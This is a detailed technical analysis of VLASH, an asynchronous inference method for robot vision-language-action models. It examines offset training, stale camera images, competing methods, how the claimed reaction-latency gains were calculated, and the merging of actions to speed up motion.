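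Tang and colleagues tested both models with the robot waiting during inference, so the comparison also shows whether offset training harms synchronous performance. After 30,000 training steps it evidently doesn't, at least on LIBERO. After 10,000 steps, the model trained with offsets scores 7 points lower, a difference that a developer who stops training early would notice.

### The added layer in π0.5

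Most VLAs pass the robot state through a projection layer, which multiplies the list of joint positions by a table of learned weights to produce a token, so nearby positions produce similar tokens. π0.5 instead writes the state into the prompt as text. Zhao and colleagues report that the software sorts each number in the state into one of 256 bins and writes the bin numbers, which took about 66 tokens in their tests.

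For a joint that turns through 180 degrees, from −90 to +90, each bin is 0.7 degrees wide. The joint's present position of 10.0 degrees falls in bin 142 and the predicted 12.5 in bin 145. To a language model these are different strings of digits, and it has to learn from examples that 142 and 145 are close together and that 145 is slightly further along. VLASH depends on such small differences, and Tang and colleagues argue that this encoding disrupts the numerical structure of the state and makes it harder to learn from.

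They therefore suggest adding a projection layer to π0.5. Its output can go into the prompt where the state text was, or into the layers that rescale values inside the part of the network that generates actions. All the new weights start at zero, so the layer doesn't change the model's behavior at first. Zhao and colleagues report that π0.5 pads the state to 32 numbers and that its action-generating part is 1,024 values wide. At those sizes, the layer would add about 33,000 weights to a model of some three billion parameters.

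Tang and colleagues write that the layer consistently makes π0.5 move more smoothly, but the first version of the paper gives no measurement of the difference. Other evidence is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, text gave the best average of the five ways to supply the state, but a projection into the prompt did better with doors, drawers and other hinged or sliding objects, adding 6.1 points against 1.6 for text. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) reports that projecting the state into the vision-language part of a VLA lowered performance, that supplying it only to the action-generating part was no better than leaving it out, and that tokens from the model's own vocabulary helped. These experiments measure task performance when the state and the image agree. They don't test whether a model can follow a state that differs from the image by a few degrees, so text could be better in general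 but worse for VLASH.

The projection layer is an architectural change, although the abstract of the first version says VLASH needs none. Plain offset training does work without one, and the LIBERO results for π0.5 come from the unmodified model. On the physical robots, however, the team used π0.5 with the projection layer in place of the text. Those results, including the faster cube sorting, therefore come from a slightly altered model, and it is hard to tell how much the alteration contributed.

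Putting the state in the prompt as text also prevents the branches from sharing one representation of the image. The image tokens can draw on the state, so a different state changes how the network represents the image. The state therefore has to move out of the prompt first. According to Agouzoul, a single pass works when the state has a separate route into the network, as it can in π0.5 through the rescaling layers. SmolVLA places the state among its input tokens, and Agouzoul concludes that it needs a separate pass for each offset. SmolVLA users can still train with offsets, but without the faster steps.

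### What the released code supports

Tang and colleagues have released code for training and running the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The code builds on LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, and works with LeRobot's recordings and supported robots. The documentation lists π0.5 and its predecessor π0 among the supported models. A developer writes the settings in a configuration file, then starts the training with one command and the robot with another. An option on the second command merges pairs of small movements to double the speed.

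The code is also meant for people without data-centre hardware. It combines shared images with LoRA, a technique that uses much less memory because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The project's task list includes fine-tuning π0.5 and π0 with LoRA in under 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available on consumer cards, and in under 8 with QLoRA, which also stores the original weights at lower precision.

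According to *VLASH Training*, the documentation for a third-party package called VLASH Forge, the infrastructure for training VLASH on several processors at once was never publicly released. VLASH Forge, which is built on the VLASH code, adds its own. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison on four H100s would need that package or something like it.

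## The camera image stays out of date

Offset training teaches a model to plan from a later robot state, but still pairs that state with the old image. MIT News wrote that VLASH also predicts the environment, but later in the same article explained that the model can't predict exactly what the environment will look like. Tang and colleagues also write that the future observation is unknown.

### When an old image matters

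The harm from an outdated image depends on how far things move during the delay. With π0.5 on an RTX 5090, the delay is two 20-millisecond control steps, or 40 milliseconds. In that time, a ball rolling at half a metre a second moves 20 millimetres, enough to spoil a careful grasp. A table-tennis ball flying at 5 metres a second moves 200 millimetres, more than the width of a bat. A cube on a still table doesn't move, so the old image still shows its correct position.

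Even when nothing else in the scene moves, the robot changes what the cameras see. The arm is in the picture, a camera on the wrist moves with the hand, and a cube in the gripper moves too. These changes are small over two or three steps. Tang and colleagues describe the LIBERO tasks as slowly changing, and they expected asynchronous methods to behave similarly on them. That is reasonable for the delays of one to three steps that they tested, but not for much longer ones.

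In *SR-VLA*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an object moves unexpectedly. On one group of LIBERO tasks, they shifted the target object by 1, 3 or 5 centimetres while π0.5 was carrying out a chunk of five actions. They compared VLASH, synchronous inference and their own method, which checks its predictions against a new image before the robot acts on them. All three succeeded less often as the shift grew. Synchronous inference fell from 97.8 per cent with no shift to 72.2 per cent at 5 centimetres, even though it takes a new image before every chunk. Their own method matched synchronous inference with no shift and at 5 centimetres, and its advantage over VLASH was largest at 3 centimetres.

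An outdated image therefore can't explain all the harm. The test was also fairly easy for VLASH. With an offset of two, VLASH takes its image after the third of the five actions. The shifts came before the first, third or fifth action, so in about two cases out of three the object had already moved when the camera took the image.

### Hitting a target that has moved

VLASH returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves in the team's tests, so a robot can sometimes hit a moving target using an out-of-date image. This is partly because a robot that runs the model continuously soon gets another image. Offset training may also help, because it trains the model to predict later actions from an earlier image, which could teach it how things usually move.

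If a conveyor belt carries cubes at 100 millimetres a second, each cube moves 10 millimetres during a 100-millisecond delay. In the recordings, the person steering the robot reached for each cube where it was at the time, so an example with a 100-millisecond offset pairs an image of the cube with a reach towards a point 10 millimetres further along the belt. If the belt always runs at that speed, the model can learn this lead from the data without calculating a speed.

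If the belt can run at anything from 50 to 150 millimetres a second, the robot has to aim between 5 and 15 millimetres ahead of the cube's position in the image. VLASH gives the model images from a single moment, and a still image of a cube looks much the same at any speed. The model's best estimate would be a lead of about 10 millimetres, which would be off by up to 5 millimetres.

This explanation is an inference, and no published test seems to isolate it. A good test would compare targets on regular and irregular paths under the same delay. The effect can't be unique to offset training, because ordinary fine-tuning already trains the model to predict the tenth action of a chunk from an image ten steps old. It also can't help in whack-a-mole, the other fast game in the team's tests, because the targets light up at random, so the robot has to see the target first.

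*F2F-AP* (2026) describes a method for handling moving objects that predicts how parts of the image will move during the delay, builds a future observation from that prediction, and uses it to plan. Its tests included objects moving along irregular, random paths. Like VLASH, the method sets how far ahead to predict by rounding the total delay up to whole control steps. Its planning model is a Diffusion Policy, an earlier type of action generator, rather than a VLA.

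### Predicting the image features as well

Jiang and colleagues made the main criticism of VLASH on this point in July 2026, the month of the MIT announcement. They argued that correcting the state isn't enough, because the camera's view also changes as the robot moves. Their method, FutureRTC, predicts both the state and the view. It leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a small adapter network that alters the inputs. With π0.5, the adapter has 6.45 million parameters and adds 3.64 milliseconds to a run of 98.8 milliseconds.

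The adapter starts from the same rolled-forward state as VLASH. A few layers take this estimate and the length of the delay, and output a correction. They are trained to predict the difference between the estimate and the arm's actual later position in the recording. If a joint regularly ends up at 12.2 degrees when the estimate is 12.5, the adapter learns to subtract about 0.3 degrees.

Predicting a full picture would be slow, so FutureRTC predicts features, the numbers that the VLA's image encoder computes for each patch of an image. The adapter receives the old features, the corrected state and the actions that the robot will carry out during the delay. It estimates how the content of the image will shift, then blends old and shifted features patch by patch:

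z_trans = (1 − α) · z_old + α · z_shifted

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 for a patch of bare table, which keeps its old features, and close to 1 for a patch that the gripper is moving into, which takes its features from where the gripper was before.

Shifting can't supply anything that the old image didn't contain, such as a piece of table that the arm was covering or a towel that the fingers have just squeezed. The adapter therefore generates new content, r, and adds it with a second weight, β:

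ẑ = z_trans + β · r

It can also use the features of an initial image to fill in areas that the arm uncovers.

Predicted features can be close to the true ones and still lead the VLA to generate different actions. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a consistency loss, which compares actions during training. The unchanged VLA generates one action chunk from the predicted inputs and another from the true later inputs in the recording, and training reduces the squared difference between them. Each chunk comes from a single refinement pass to save computation. The consistency loss has ten times the weight of either the state error or the feature error.

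The prediction relies on the robot's own upcoming actions, which don't include the movement of other objects, such as a rolling ball. FutureRTC therefore mainly corrects the parts of the image that the robot itself changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle in scenes dominated by other moving agents.

### Results at long delays

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO with K = 25 and delays of 5 to 20 steps. At 30 steps a second, 20 steps last two thirds of a second, a realistic delay for a distant server or a low-power computer. The naive method in this comparison discards actions whose time has passed. With synchronous inference, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 per cent of attempts and SmolVLA in 77.6 per cent.

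| Delay (steps) | π0.5: naive | π0.5: VLASH | π0.5: FutureRTC | SmolVLA: naive | SmolVLA: VLASH | SmolVLA: FutureRTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.5% | 88.0% | 94.2% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 71.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 69.4% |

At a delay of five steps, VLASH did slightly worse than the naive method. From ten steps onwards it did better, but FutureRTC scored well above both. The differences were largest on the group with the longest tasks, where π0.5 at a delay of 20 steps scored 45.0 per cent with the naive method, 67.3 with VLASH and 80.2 with FutureRTC. Objects in LIBERO don't move unless the robot moves them, so an old image seems to hurt performance substantially even in a static scene if the delay is long enough.

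On the fast Kinetix tasks, FutureRTC's success rate was only 3.0 percentage points lower with a four-step delay than with no delay. It did better than VLASH overall, but at delays of zero or one step it did slightly worse than several methods that retrain the model.

Jiang and colleagues also ran π0.5 on an AgileX Cobot Magic, a robot with two arms and three cameras. The robot stacked plates, folded a towel and hung cups on a rack. They fine-tuned the model on 100 recordings per task and ran 20 trials per method. The delay was five steps, and in a second round they added 150 milliseconds to bring it to ten. On all three tasks, FutureRTC had a higher success rate and finished in fewer steps than VLASH, RTC and the naive method, and the gap grew with the longer delay. Nothing in these tasks moves on its own, so the results provide little evidence about moving targets.

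### What the ablation can and can't show

To find out which input matters more, the team took models fine-tuned in the usual way and replaced the old image, the old state or both with the true later ones, which can only be done in a simulator. In every case below, the robot carried out the new chunk from its first action.

| Image | State | π0.5, 5 steps | π0.5, 20 steps | SmolVLA, 5 steps | SmolVLA, 20 steps |
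|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 46.9% | 2.5% | 26.1% | 0.7% |
| Old | Later | 47.2% | 1.9% | 44.6% | 6.6% |
| Later | Old | 96.3% | 95.8% | 61.7% | 16.4% |
| Later | Later | 96.6% | 96.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% |

π0.5's actions depend almost entirely on the image. Giving it a perfectly accurate later state made no real difference. This is much stronger evidence that the model makes little use of the state than the small gap Tang and colleagues found when they removed the state. SmolVLA, which receives the state through a projection layer, needs both inputs.

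The team's ablation, which added the parts of FutureRTC one at a time, gave similar results. With only the state correction, π0.5 scored 47.0 per cent at a delay of 5 steps and 2.9 per cent at 20. Adding predicted image features raised these scores to 94.3 and 87.0 per cent. The consistency loss made no difference at 5 steps and added 1.5 points at 20.

The ablation supports Tang and colleagues' claim that a later state is of little use without the right training. Jiang and colleagues froze the base models, which had not gone through offset training and so had never learned to follow the state when it conflicted with the image. The state-only version of FutureRTC is roughly VLASH without offset training. With offset training, VLASH scored 88.0 per cent at 5 steps and 74.5 per cent at 20 in the same paper.

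The direct comparison is fairer evidence against VLASH, which still trails FutureRTC there by 6 to 14 points with π0.5. The two methods have not yet been combined. VLASH's training also includes an offset of zero, where image and state match, so the model should be able to use predicted image features. It is unclear how much they would add.

### World models as a remedy

According to MIT News, the VLASH team wants to make a similar extension by combining VLASH with world models, networks that predict what a robot will see next. Song Han spoke of moving to "world action models", which generate both future images and actions. The team doesn't appear to have published such a combination yet, but other groups have built related systems.

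*Streaming-WAM* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) adapts a world action model to asynchronous inference. At each update, the model receives a new image and the next eight actions the robot will carry out. It predicts the coming images from those actions and uses that prediction while generating the rest of a 32-action chunk. On LIBERO, it succeeded in 98.35 per cent of attempts. When the image prediction didn't use the eight actions, the success rate fell to 95.50 per cent, with most of the drop on the longest tasks.

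A physical robot took an average of 38 seconds to stamp a sheet of paper with the new system, down from 90 with a slower synchronous model. The synchronous model refines its predicted images ten times instead of once, so asynchronous inference accounts for only part of the gain. On an RTX 5090, every update finished within the available 267 milliseconds, which suggests that image prediction is no longer too slow for this use.

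The robot may not need a full image. Yang and colleagues use a network of 40 million parameters, which they call a lightweight "world model", to predict a compressed version of the VLA's internal features. The network also estimates its own confidence. In one example run, confidence fell as the robot grasped and placed a bowl, so the system processed a new image. VLASH's estimate of the robot's state is also least reliable during contact.

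*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes further than FutureRTC by training the action-generating part of the VLA together with the predictor. The predictor estimates the later robot state and image features from the present inputs and the upcoming actions. The action-generating part learns to produce the right actions from both these predictions and real inputs. This resembles offset training, but with a predicted image in place of the old one.

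The table shows their LIBERO success rates, published in November. The robot carried out 10 actions from each chunk at the two shorter delays and 15 at the longest.

| Delay (steps) | π0.5: naive | π0.5: VLASH | π0.5: JEPA-Tuner | SmolVLA: naive | SmolVLA: VLASH | SmolVLA: JEPA-Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.5% | 52.5% | 95.8% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 45.7% | 85.4% | 68.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
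| 15 | 32.4% | 22.2% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 72.1% |

The VLASH results for π0.5 look odd. With a delay of five steps, 52.5 per cent is far below the 88.0 that Jiang and colleagues measured, and not far above the 47.0 of their frozen model with a corrected state. Perhaps offset training didn't work in this run. The SmolVLA results are easier to believe. There, JEPA-Tuner's lead over VLASH grows from 1 point to nearly 11 as the delay increases, as one would expect if the old image is the problem.

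On a separate set of simulated tasks, Qu and colleagues measured how well JEPA-Tuner predicts the gripper's position ten steps ahead. With π0.5, the average error was 5.0 millimetres, compared with 63.2 millimetres when the present position was used as the prediction. They don't report the error for VLASH's method of summing the upcoming actions, which might have done about as well.

They also tested SmolVLA on two kinds of physical robot, with delays of half a second to a second. For the longest delay, the robot was in Minnesota and the model ran on a server in New York. At that delay, JEPA-Tuner put the correct cube in a tray in 12 of 20 trials, against 9 for the naive method and 11 for a training-based version of RTC. It was best or joint best in seven of the eight combinations of task and delay, often by only a few trials. The tests didn't include VLASH, and the objects stayed still until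 the robot touched them. JEPA-Tuner also needs a separately trained model for each delay, whereas one VLASH model handles a range of delays.

No world model can predict that someone will nudge the table, so the robot needs a new image to detect it. The system of Zhang and colleagues takes one before each chunk. While the robot moves, a small network predicts the next image and the VLA plans from it. When the real image arrives, the system compares the two and recomputes the parts that differ too much. This check raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO from 87.3 to 96.9 per cent. However, it makes the robot pause for an average of 48 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 128 under synchronous inference, which brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous inference is meant to remove.

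*RAVEL* (2026) avoids both the pause and the prediction. While the large part of the VLA is still processing an older image, a small, fast encoder passes the current image and robot state directly to the part that generates actions. The robot can then adjust its next movements to changes before the large part has finished.

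## How quickly the robot can react

When someone nudges the table, the robot can't respond until the camera has taken a new image, the model has processed it, and the controller has switched to the resulting actions. The **maximum reaction latency** is the time from a change in the scene to the first action that accounts for it, when the change comes at the worst possible moment. The 11.8-fold gain in the abstract of the revised VLASH paper is a ratio of two such times.

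### The worst moment for a change

The robot reacts slowest to a change that happens just after the camera has taken an image, because the model then computes a chunk of actions that can't reflect the change. The robot takes time D to carry out a chunk, and the model takes time L to compute one. The revised version uses chunks of 25 actions at 50 steps a second, so D is 500 milliseconds. On an H100 data-centre processor, L is 23.2 milliseconds with one camera image.

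Suppose the robot uses synchronous inference, and the cube moves just after the camera takes an image at 0 milliseconds. The model finishes its chunk at 23.2 milliseconds, and the robot carries it out until 523.2 milliseconds. The camera takes the next image only then, and the model needs another 23.2 milliseconds to turn it into actions, so the robot responds at 546.4 milliseconds.

With asynchronous inference on the continuous schedule, the next run starts as soon as the last one ends. The camera takes its next image at 23.2 milliseconds, and the actions based on it are ready at 46.4. The general formulas are:

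Synchronous: L + D + L = D + 2L

Asynchronous, running continuously: L + L = 2L

Their ratio simplifies to 1 + D/2L, which is 11.8 for the H100. A slower processor gives a smaller ratio, because L grows and D stays the same. The table applies these formulas to the H100 and the three consumer processors that the team timed for the first version.

| Processor | L (ms) | Synchronous, D + 2L (ms) | Asynchronous, 2L (ms) | Ratio |
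|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 23.2 | 546.4 | 46.4 | 11.8 |
| RTX 5090 | 30.4 | 560.8 | 60.8 | 9.2 |
| RTX 4090 | 36.1 | 572.2 | 72.2 | 7.9 |
| RTX 5070 | 64.1 | 628.2 | 128.2 | 4.9 |

With the revised version's faster setup, the RTX 4090 takes 32.3 milliseconds and the ratio rises to 8.7. A robot with an ordinary graphics card can therefore expect a five- to ninefold gain by this measure.

Real-time chunking (RTC) gains a little less because it does extra computation in every run, and each extra millisecond adds two milliseconds to the maximum reaction latency. If RTC added 10 milliseconds of computation on the H100, for example, its maximum reaction latency would be 66.4 milliseconds instead of 46.4, and the ratio would fall from 11.8 to 8.2.

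The formulas also ignore the controller's fixed time steps. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FASTER*, a paper on how fast VLAs react, that a run seldom ends exactly on a control step, so the next run has to wait for one. At 50 steps a second, the H100's 23.2-millisecond run takes two steps, or 40 milliseconds. The asynchronous robot then needs up to 80 milliseconds to react and the synchronous one up to 580, a ratio of 7.3. The RTX 5090 and the RTX 4090 also need two steps per run, so the H100 has no advantage over either at this control rate.

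### Why the first version reported 17.4 times

The first version of the paper calculated reaction time differently, as D + L for synchronous inference and L alone for asynchronous inference. On the RTX 5090, its fastest processor, that gave 530.4 milliseconds for synchronous inference and 30.4 milliseconds for asynchronous inference, a 17.4-fold difference. Tang and colleagues still give the 17.4 figure on their project page.

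An asynchronous delay of L, the time for one run of the model, is the best case, in which a change happens just before the camera takes an image. The earlier calculation, which gave a ratio of 17.4 between the synchronous and asynchronous delays for the RTX 5090, left out one run of the model from both. Including it adds 6 per cent to the synchronous delay and doubles the asynchronous one, so the ratio drops to 9.2.

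The ratio fell from 17.4 to 11.8 because the corrected formula lowered it by more than the faster processor raised it. Under the old formula, the ratio on the H100 would have been 22.6. VLASH did not become slower between the two versions.

### How much comes from looking more often

In this comparison, the synchronous robot acts for half a second on each image, while the asynchronous one takes a new image about every 23 milliseconds. The next table varies the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk, again with an H100 and 50 steps a second. The last column is for an asynchronous robot that carries out as many actions per chunk as the synchronous one, so its maximum reaction latency is D + L.

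| Actions per chunk | Synchronous: longest reaction (ms) | Synchronous: share of time standing still | Asynchronous, same chunk: longest reaction (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 546.4 | 4% | 523.2 |
| 10 | 246.4 | 10% | 223.2 |
| 5 | 146.4 | 19% | 123.2 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 37% | 63.2 |

When the synchronous and asynchronous robots both carry out 25 actions per chunk, asynchronous inference shortens the longest reaction time by only 4 per cent. Nearly all of the 11.8-fold gain comes from starting new inference runs more often. If the synchronous robot carried out only five actions per chunk, the continuously running one would react 3.2 times faster instead of 11.8 times.

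The size of the ratio depends mainly on how long the synchronous robot acts without looking, which the experimenters choose. The comparison isn't unfair, since 25 actions per chunk is a normal setting for π0.5 and a synchronous robot that looked more often would also stop more often.

Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion four months before the MIT announcement. They treat the reaction time as random because a ball or a hand can move at any point in the cycle. It is equally likely to be anywhere from L, if the movement comes just before the camera takes an image, to the maximum. For the same chunk length, switching to asynchronous inference cuts the average reaction time by only half of L, or 11.6 milliseconds on the H100.

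They also compared the two modes using the shortest chunk that an asynchronous robot can use without pausing. With π0.5 on an RTX 4090 at 30 steps a second, each run of the model took 80 milliseconds including communication, so the shortest such chunk was three actions. Reaction time averaged 170 milliseconds for synchronous inference and 130 for asynchronous, a ratio of 1.3. The asynchronous robot would react sooner to 72 per cent of randomly timed events.

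These formulas also apply to naive asynchronous inference, which has the same L and can run just as often as VLASH, so its maximum reaction latency is the same. Lu and colleagues didn't time earlier asynchronous methods, including VLASH, separately, because they all follow the same timing.

A robot that starts a new chunk every 40 milliseconds switches chunks 25 times a second, and with naive asynchronous inference each switch can jerk the arm. *React When You Need To* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which short gaps between model runs make reactions faster and long gaps keep the motion more continuous. The paper's method keeps the gaps long and starts an early run when a small estimator detects that the scene has changed. VLASH is instead designed to make frequent switches harmless. If this works, the robot can use the short reaction time and still move accurately.

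A robot running VLASH doesn't necessarily react fast, either. In the cube tests of the first version, with 24 actions per chunk, its longest reaction time would have been more than 0.9 seconds. Wu and colleagues, who work at the robot maker Magiclab, ran VLASH only twice a second in their T-shirt-folding trials because that rate had worked best in preliminary tests. At that rate, the robot could take about 560 milliseconds to respond to a change, only slightly less than the roughly 620 milliseconds for a synchronous robot with half-second chunks on the same processor.

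### The search for the 30-fold figure

MIT News wrote that VLASH accelerates reaction speeds "more than 30-fold", but didn't give a processor, chunk length or source for the figure. Two days later, McLeod used the revised version's figure of 11.8-fold, although his headline calls it a cut in "execution latency". The figure describes how soon the robot responds to a change, not how fast it carries out its movements.

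The 30-fold figure seems to have no published source. It isn't in the abstract of either version of the paper. The latency table goes up to only 17.4 in the first version and 11.8 in the revised one. The first version's appendix has no reaction times, and there is no public conference version.

The researchers explained to Live Science that the tests behind the other figure used longer action sequences and slower hardware, and that 11.8 "may better represent recent practical settings". Live Science attributes the other figure to an earlier version of the paper. The November 2025 version doesn't contain it, so the earlier version may have been a manuscript that the team never posted, perhaps the one for the conference.

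Longer action sequences could easily produce the higher figure, though this is a guess at how it was calculated. If the synchronous robot carried out all 50 actions of a chunk at 50 steps a second, D would be 1,000 milliseconds. On the RTX 5090, the first version's formula would then give reaction times of 1,030.4 and 30.4 milliseconds, a ratio of 33.9. The revised formula would give a ratio of about 17 for the same chunk and processor. Slower hardware can't explain the higher figure, because a larger L lowers the ratio.

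MIT News also attributed the gain to removing the lag between chunks. For a robot with half-second chunks, removing that lag alone shortens the longest reaction time by only a few per cent.

### Delays before and after the model runs

The 46.4 milliseconds cover only the model's running time. The camera first has to record an image and send it to the computer, and the motors have to respond afterwards. Wu and colleagues published measurements of these delays on their robot in September 2026.

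The researchers made the joints swing back and forth smoothly and regularly in front of a screen showing the computer's clock. A camera filmed the screen and a marker on the arm. They compared the clock time visible in each image with the time the image arrived to find how old the image was. They calculated the other delays from the lags between the commanded motion, the marker's filmed motion and the reported joint positions.

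| Delay | Average (ms) | Effect on the reaction to something seen |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording of the image to the camera's timestamp | 17.7 | Adds once |
| From the timestamp to the image's arrival at the computer | 32.8 | Adds once |
| One run of π0.5 on an RTX 4090 D | 61.6 | Adds up to twice |
| From a command to the arm's movement | 15.3 | Adds once |
| From the arm's real position to its arrival at the computer | 26.4 | None, because it overlaps with the wait for the image |

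The camera and the motors together add 65.8 milliseconds. With these delays, an asynchronous robot using an H100 would need up to 112 milliseconds to react and a synchronous one up to 612, so the ratio between them falls from 11.8 to 5.5. A camera that takes 30 images a second can add another 33 milliseconds, because a change that happens just after one image won't appear until the next, and this lowers the ratio to 4.4. The numbers come from one robot with one type of camera, but most robots will have delays of this kind.

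The extra delays affect both robots equally, so the time saved stays at 500 milliseconds. This saving is more useful than the ratio for judging whether a robot can catch a sliding cup.

These delays also limit what a faster model can achieve. Wu and colleagues cut the model's time from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds by generating each chunk in two refinement passes instead of ten. If the robot ran the model continuously, its longest reaction time would fall from 189 to 110 milliseconds, and the camera and motors would account for 60 per cent of the new total. Their measurements leave out the network between the robot and the machine that runs the model. Jiang and colleagues reported a total of about 170 milliseconds per run with the network included. At that speed, even a robot that ran the model continuously could take 340 milliseconds to react.

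### Returning a table-tennis ball

A table-tennis ball moving at 5 metres a second travels the 2.74-metre length of the table in about 0.55 seconds. By the formula for the RTX 5090, a synchronous robot with half-second chunks could need 0.56 seconds to begin its response. It could respond sooner if it saw the ball early in its flight, but it would then have to plan the whole stroke from one image.

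The VLASH team told Live Science that their system processes 15 to 30 observations a second, which gives it 8 to 16 images of the same flight. It can start with a rough movement and correct it as the ball approaches.

In the revised version of the paper, the team tested this with 20 serves per method. VLASH returned 11 (55 per cent), while synchronous inference, naive asynchronous inference and RTC returned none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 34 to 74 per cent for VLASH and 0 to 16 per cent for each of the others. If VLASH and one of the other methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise about once in 7,000 such comparisons. The test is good evidence that VLASH did better under these conditions, but it gives only a rough idea of VLASH's success rate.

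In one condition, the team doubled the movement speed for all the methods by merging actions. This helps the synchronous robot in one way, because a 25-action chunk takes 250 milliseconds instead of 500 and the next image comes sooner. For the asynchronous methods, it makes the misalignment worse, because the arm travels twice as far while the model computes. An arm that would move 20 millimetres during the delay moves 40, so a naive chunk starts 20 millimetres further from the arm's actual position. Doubled speed therefore suits VLASH, which corrects for this movement. A test at normal speed would show whether the rivals fail because of the task or the speed.

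Lu and colleagues also ran a table-tennis test with π0.5, and the rival asynchronous methods did somewhat better in it than in the VLASH test. The team trained the model on 335 recordings, about 14 minutes in all, and gave each method 15 trials. A strong return earned a full point and a weak one half a point. Synchronous inference failed to respond to the ball, as in the VLASH test. Naive asynchronous inference and a training-based version of RTC reached some balls, though often with the racket at a poor angle because the arm had started late. RTC scored moderately higher than the naive method. The team attributed this to a smoother swing, since both methods react equally fast.

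The test didn't include VLASH, and it gave half points for weak hits, so its scores are hard to compare with a count of returns. Still, it indicates that ordinary asynchronous inference isn't hopeless at table tennis, and that the doubled speed may partly explain the zeros in the VLASH test. With only 15 or 20 serves, differences between them also matter. Lu and colleagues controlled the ball's speed as well as they could, and *RAVEL* uses a launcher for its table-tennis test so that every method faces the same serves.

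### Hitting targets that light up at random

Whack-a-mole tests reaction more directly than table tennis because its targets light up at random, whereas the ball's early path in table tennis gives some warning. The team again doubled the movement speed for all the methods. VLASH scored 28.8 on average, and the three other methods scored 3.2, 8.6 and 11.0.

All four averages are multiples of 0.2, which would fit five rounds per method. VLASH would then have scored 144 points in total and its closest rival 55. If each point is one hit, that gap is far too large to come from chance variation in the number of hits. The way the team set up each method could still have affected the result, since the same people developed VLASH and ran its rivals.

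The comparison with the asynchronous rivals is more informative because their runs take as long as those of VLASH, or slightly longer for RTC, so they could detect a lit target about as soon. Yet VLASH scored at least 2.6 times as much as either. Some of that difference must come from how the arm moves after the model has detected the target. A robot that jerks at each switch, or starts its strike from a position it has already left, will miss or need a second attempt. The result fits the view that VLASH's advantage is accurate movement under frequent switching. Measuring the time from each light to the first movement, separately from the hits, would test that view properly.

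### From single returns to rallies

In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that its robot played "stable rallies" with a person and that, to its knowledge, no VLA had done so before. The evidence was a set of videos, made with the model running 15 times a second on a laptop with an RTX 5090. The revised version includes a test of 20 serves, which measures only how often the robot returns one ball.

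If each return had a 55 per cent chance of success regardless of the last, the robot would return two balls in a row 30 per cent of the time, three in a row 17 per cent and five in a row 5 per cent. On average it would manage 1.2 returns before a miss, though because the success rate comes from 20 trials, that average could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.9. Filming a long rally would be possible at this rate, but it would take many attempts.

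Returns in a real rally aren't independent, though. The arm has to get back into position after each stroke, and a poor return can lead to a difficult next ball, so the chance of returning the ball may drop as the rally goes on. But a cooperative partner can raise it by playing slowly to the same spot every time. The single-return rate isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

The definition of success also matters. In *ATHLETE* (2026), a humanoid robot playing full-size tennis hit 27 of 30 forehands, but only 14 of them cleared the net. The VLASH team counted returns, which is stricter than counting contacts. *ATHLETE* tests rallies with human partners in a separate experiment, and VLASH would need a similar one that records the length of every rally, including the short ones.

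## Merging small steps to move faster

Once a robot no longer stops to compute, the time a task takes depends almost entirely on the speed of its arm. A VLA imitates the slow pace of the recordings it learned from. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even people with over 100 hours of practice struggled to steer robot arms as fluently as they move their own hands. The operators couldn't see the scene from every side, had no sense of touch and had to cope with equipment delays.

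VLASH can exceed that pace through **action quantization**, which merges q consecutive small actions into a larger one that the robot carries out in a single control step. The robot then moves about q times as fast. Tang and colleagues took the name from language models, where quantization means storing a network's weights less precisely to make it run faster. They argue that robot recordings are also more finely divided than most tasks require. Merging actions doesn't change the network or the time it takes to run.

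### Adding up a block of actions

If each action is a change of position, the merged action is the sum of its block:

â_i = a_(iq) + a_(iq+1) + … + a_((i+1)q−1)

The hat marks a merged action. If each action is a target position, the merged action is the last target in the block.

Suppose a gripper is at the 100-millimetre mark and its next nine actions are +2, +2, +2, +2, +1, +1, +1, 0 and 0 millimetres. With q = 3, these become +6, +4 and +1. The gripper ends at 111 either way, but at 30 steps a second it gets there in 100 milliseconds instead of 300.

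The factor doesn't have to be a whole number, because the method in the revised version of the paper interpolates between actions. For q = 1.5, the controller can treat the planned positions as points on a line and read off a new target every one and a half actions. The gripper would be at 102 after one action and 104 after two, so the first target is 103. The next five are 106, 108.5, 110, 111 and 111, for a total of six actions instead of nine. Commands to open or close the gripper have to be handled separately, because averaging "open" and "closed" would leave it half closed.

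When the actions are displacements, the controller has to add them up. If it kept only the first, fourth and seventh actions, the gripper in the example would travel 5 millimetres (2 + 2 + 1) instead of the planned 11.

*Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) found a milder form of this error in FreeSpeed, a method that scales up individual actions instead of adding them. When Chen ran FreeSpeed asynchronously in simulation, π0.5's successes fell from 45 in 50 attempts to 20. Adding the actions instead raised them to 47.

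### Two causes of the faster work

In the first version's cube tests, removing the pauses cut the average task time from 21 seconds to 18.8, making the robot 1.12 times as fast. With 24 actions per chunk and a delay of four steps, a waiting robot needed at most 28 steps for what a non-stop robot did in 24. Removing the pauses could therefore make the robot at most 1.17 times as fast, unless it also needed fewer movements, for example because it missed fewer grasps.

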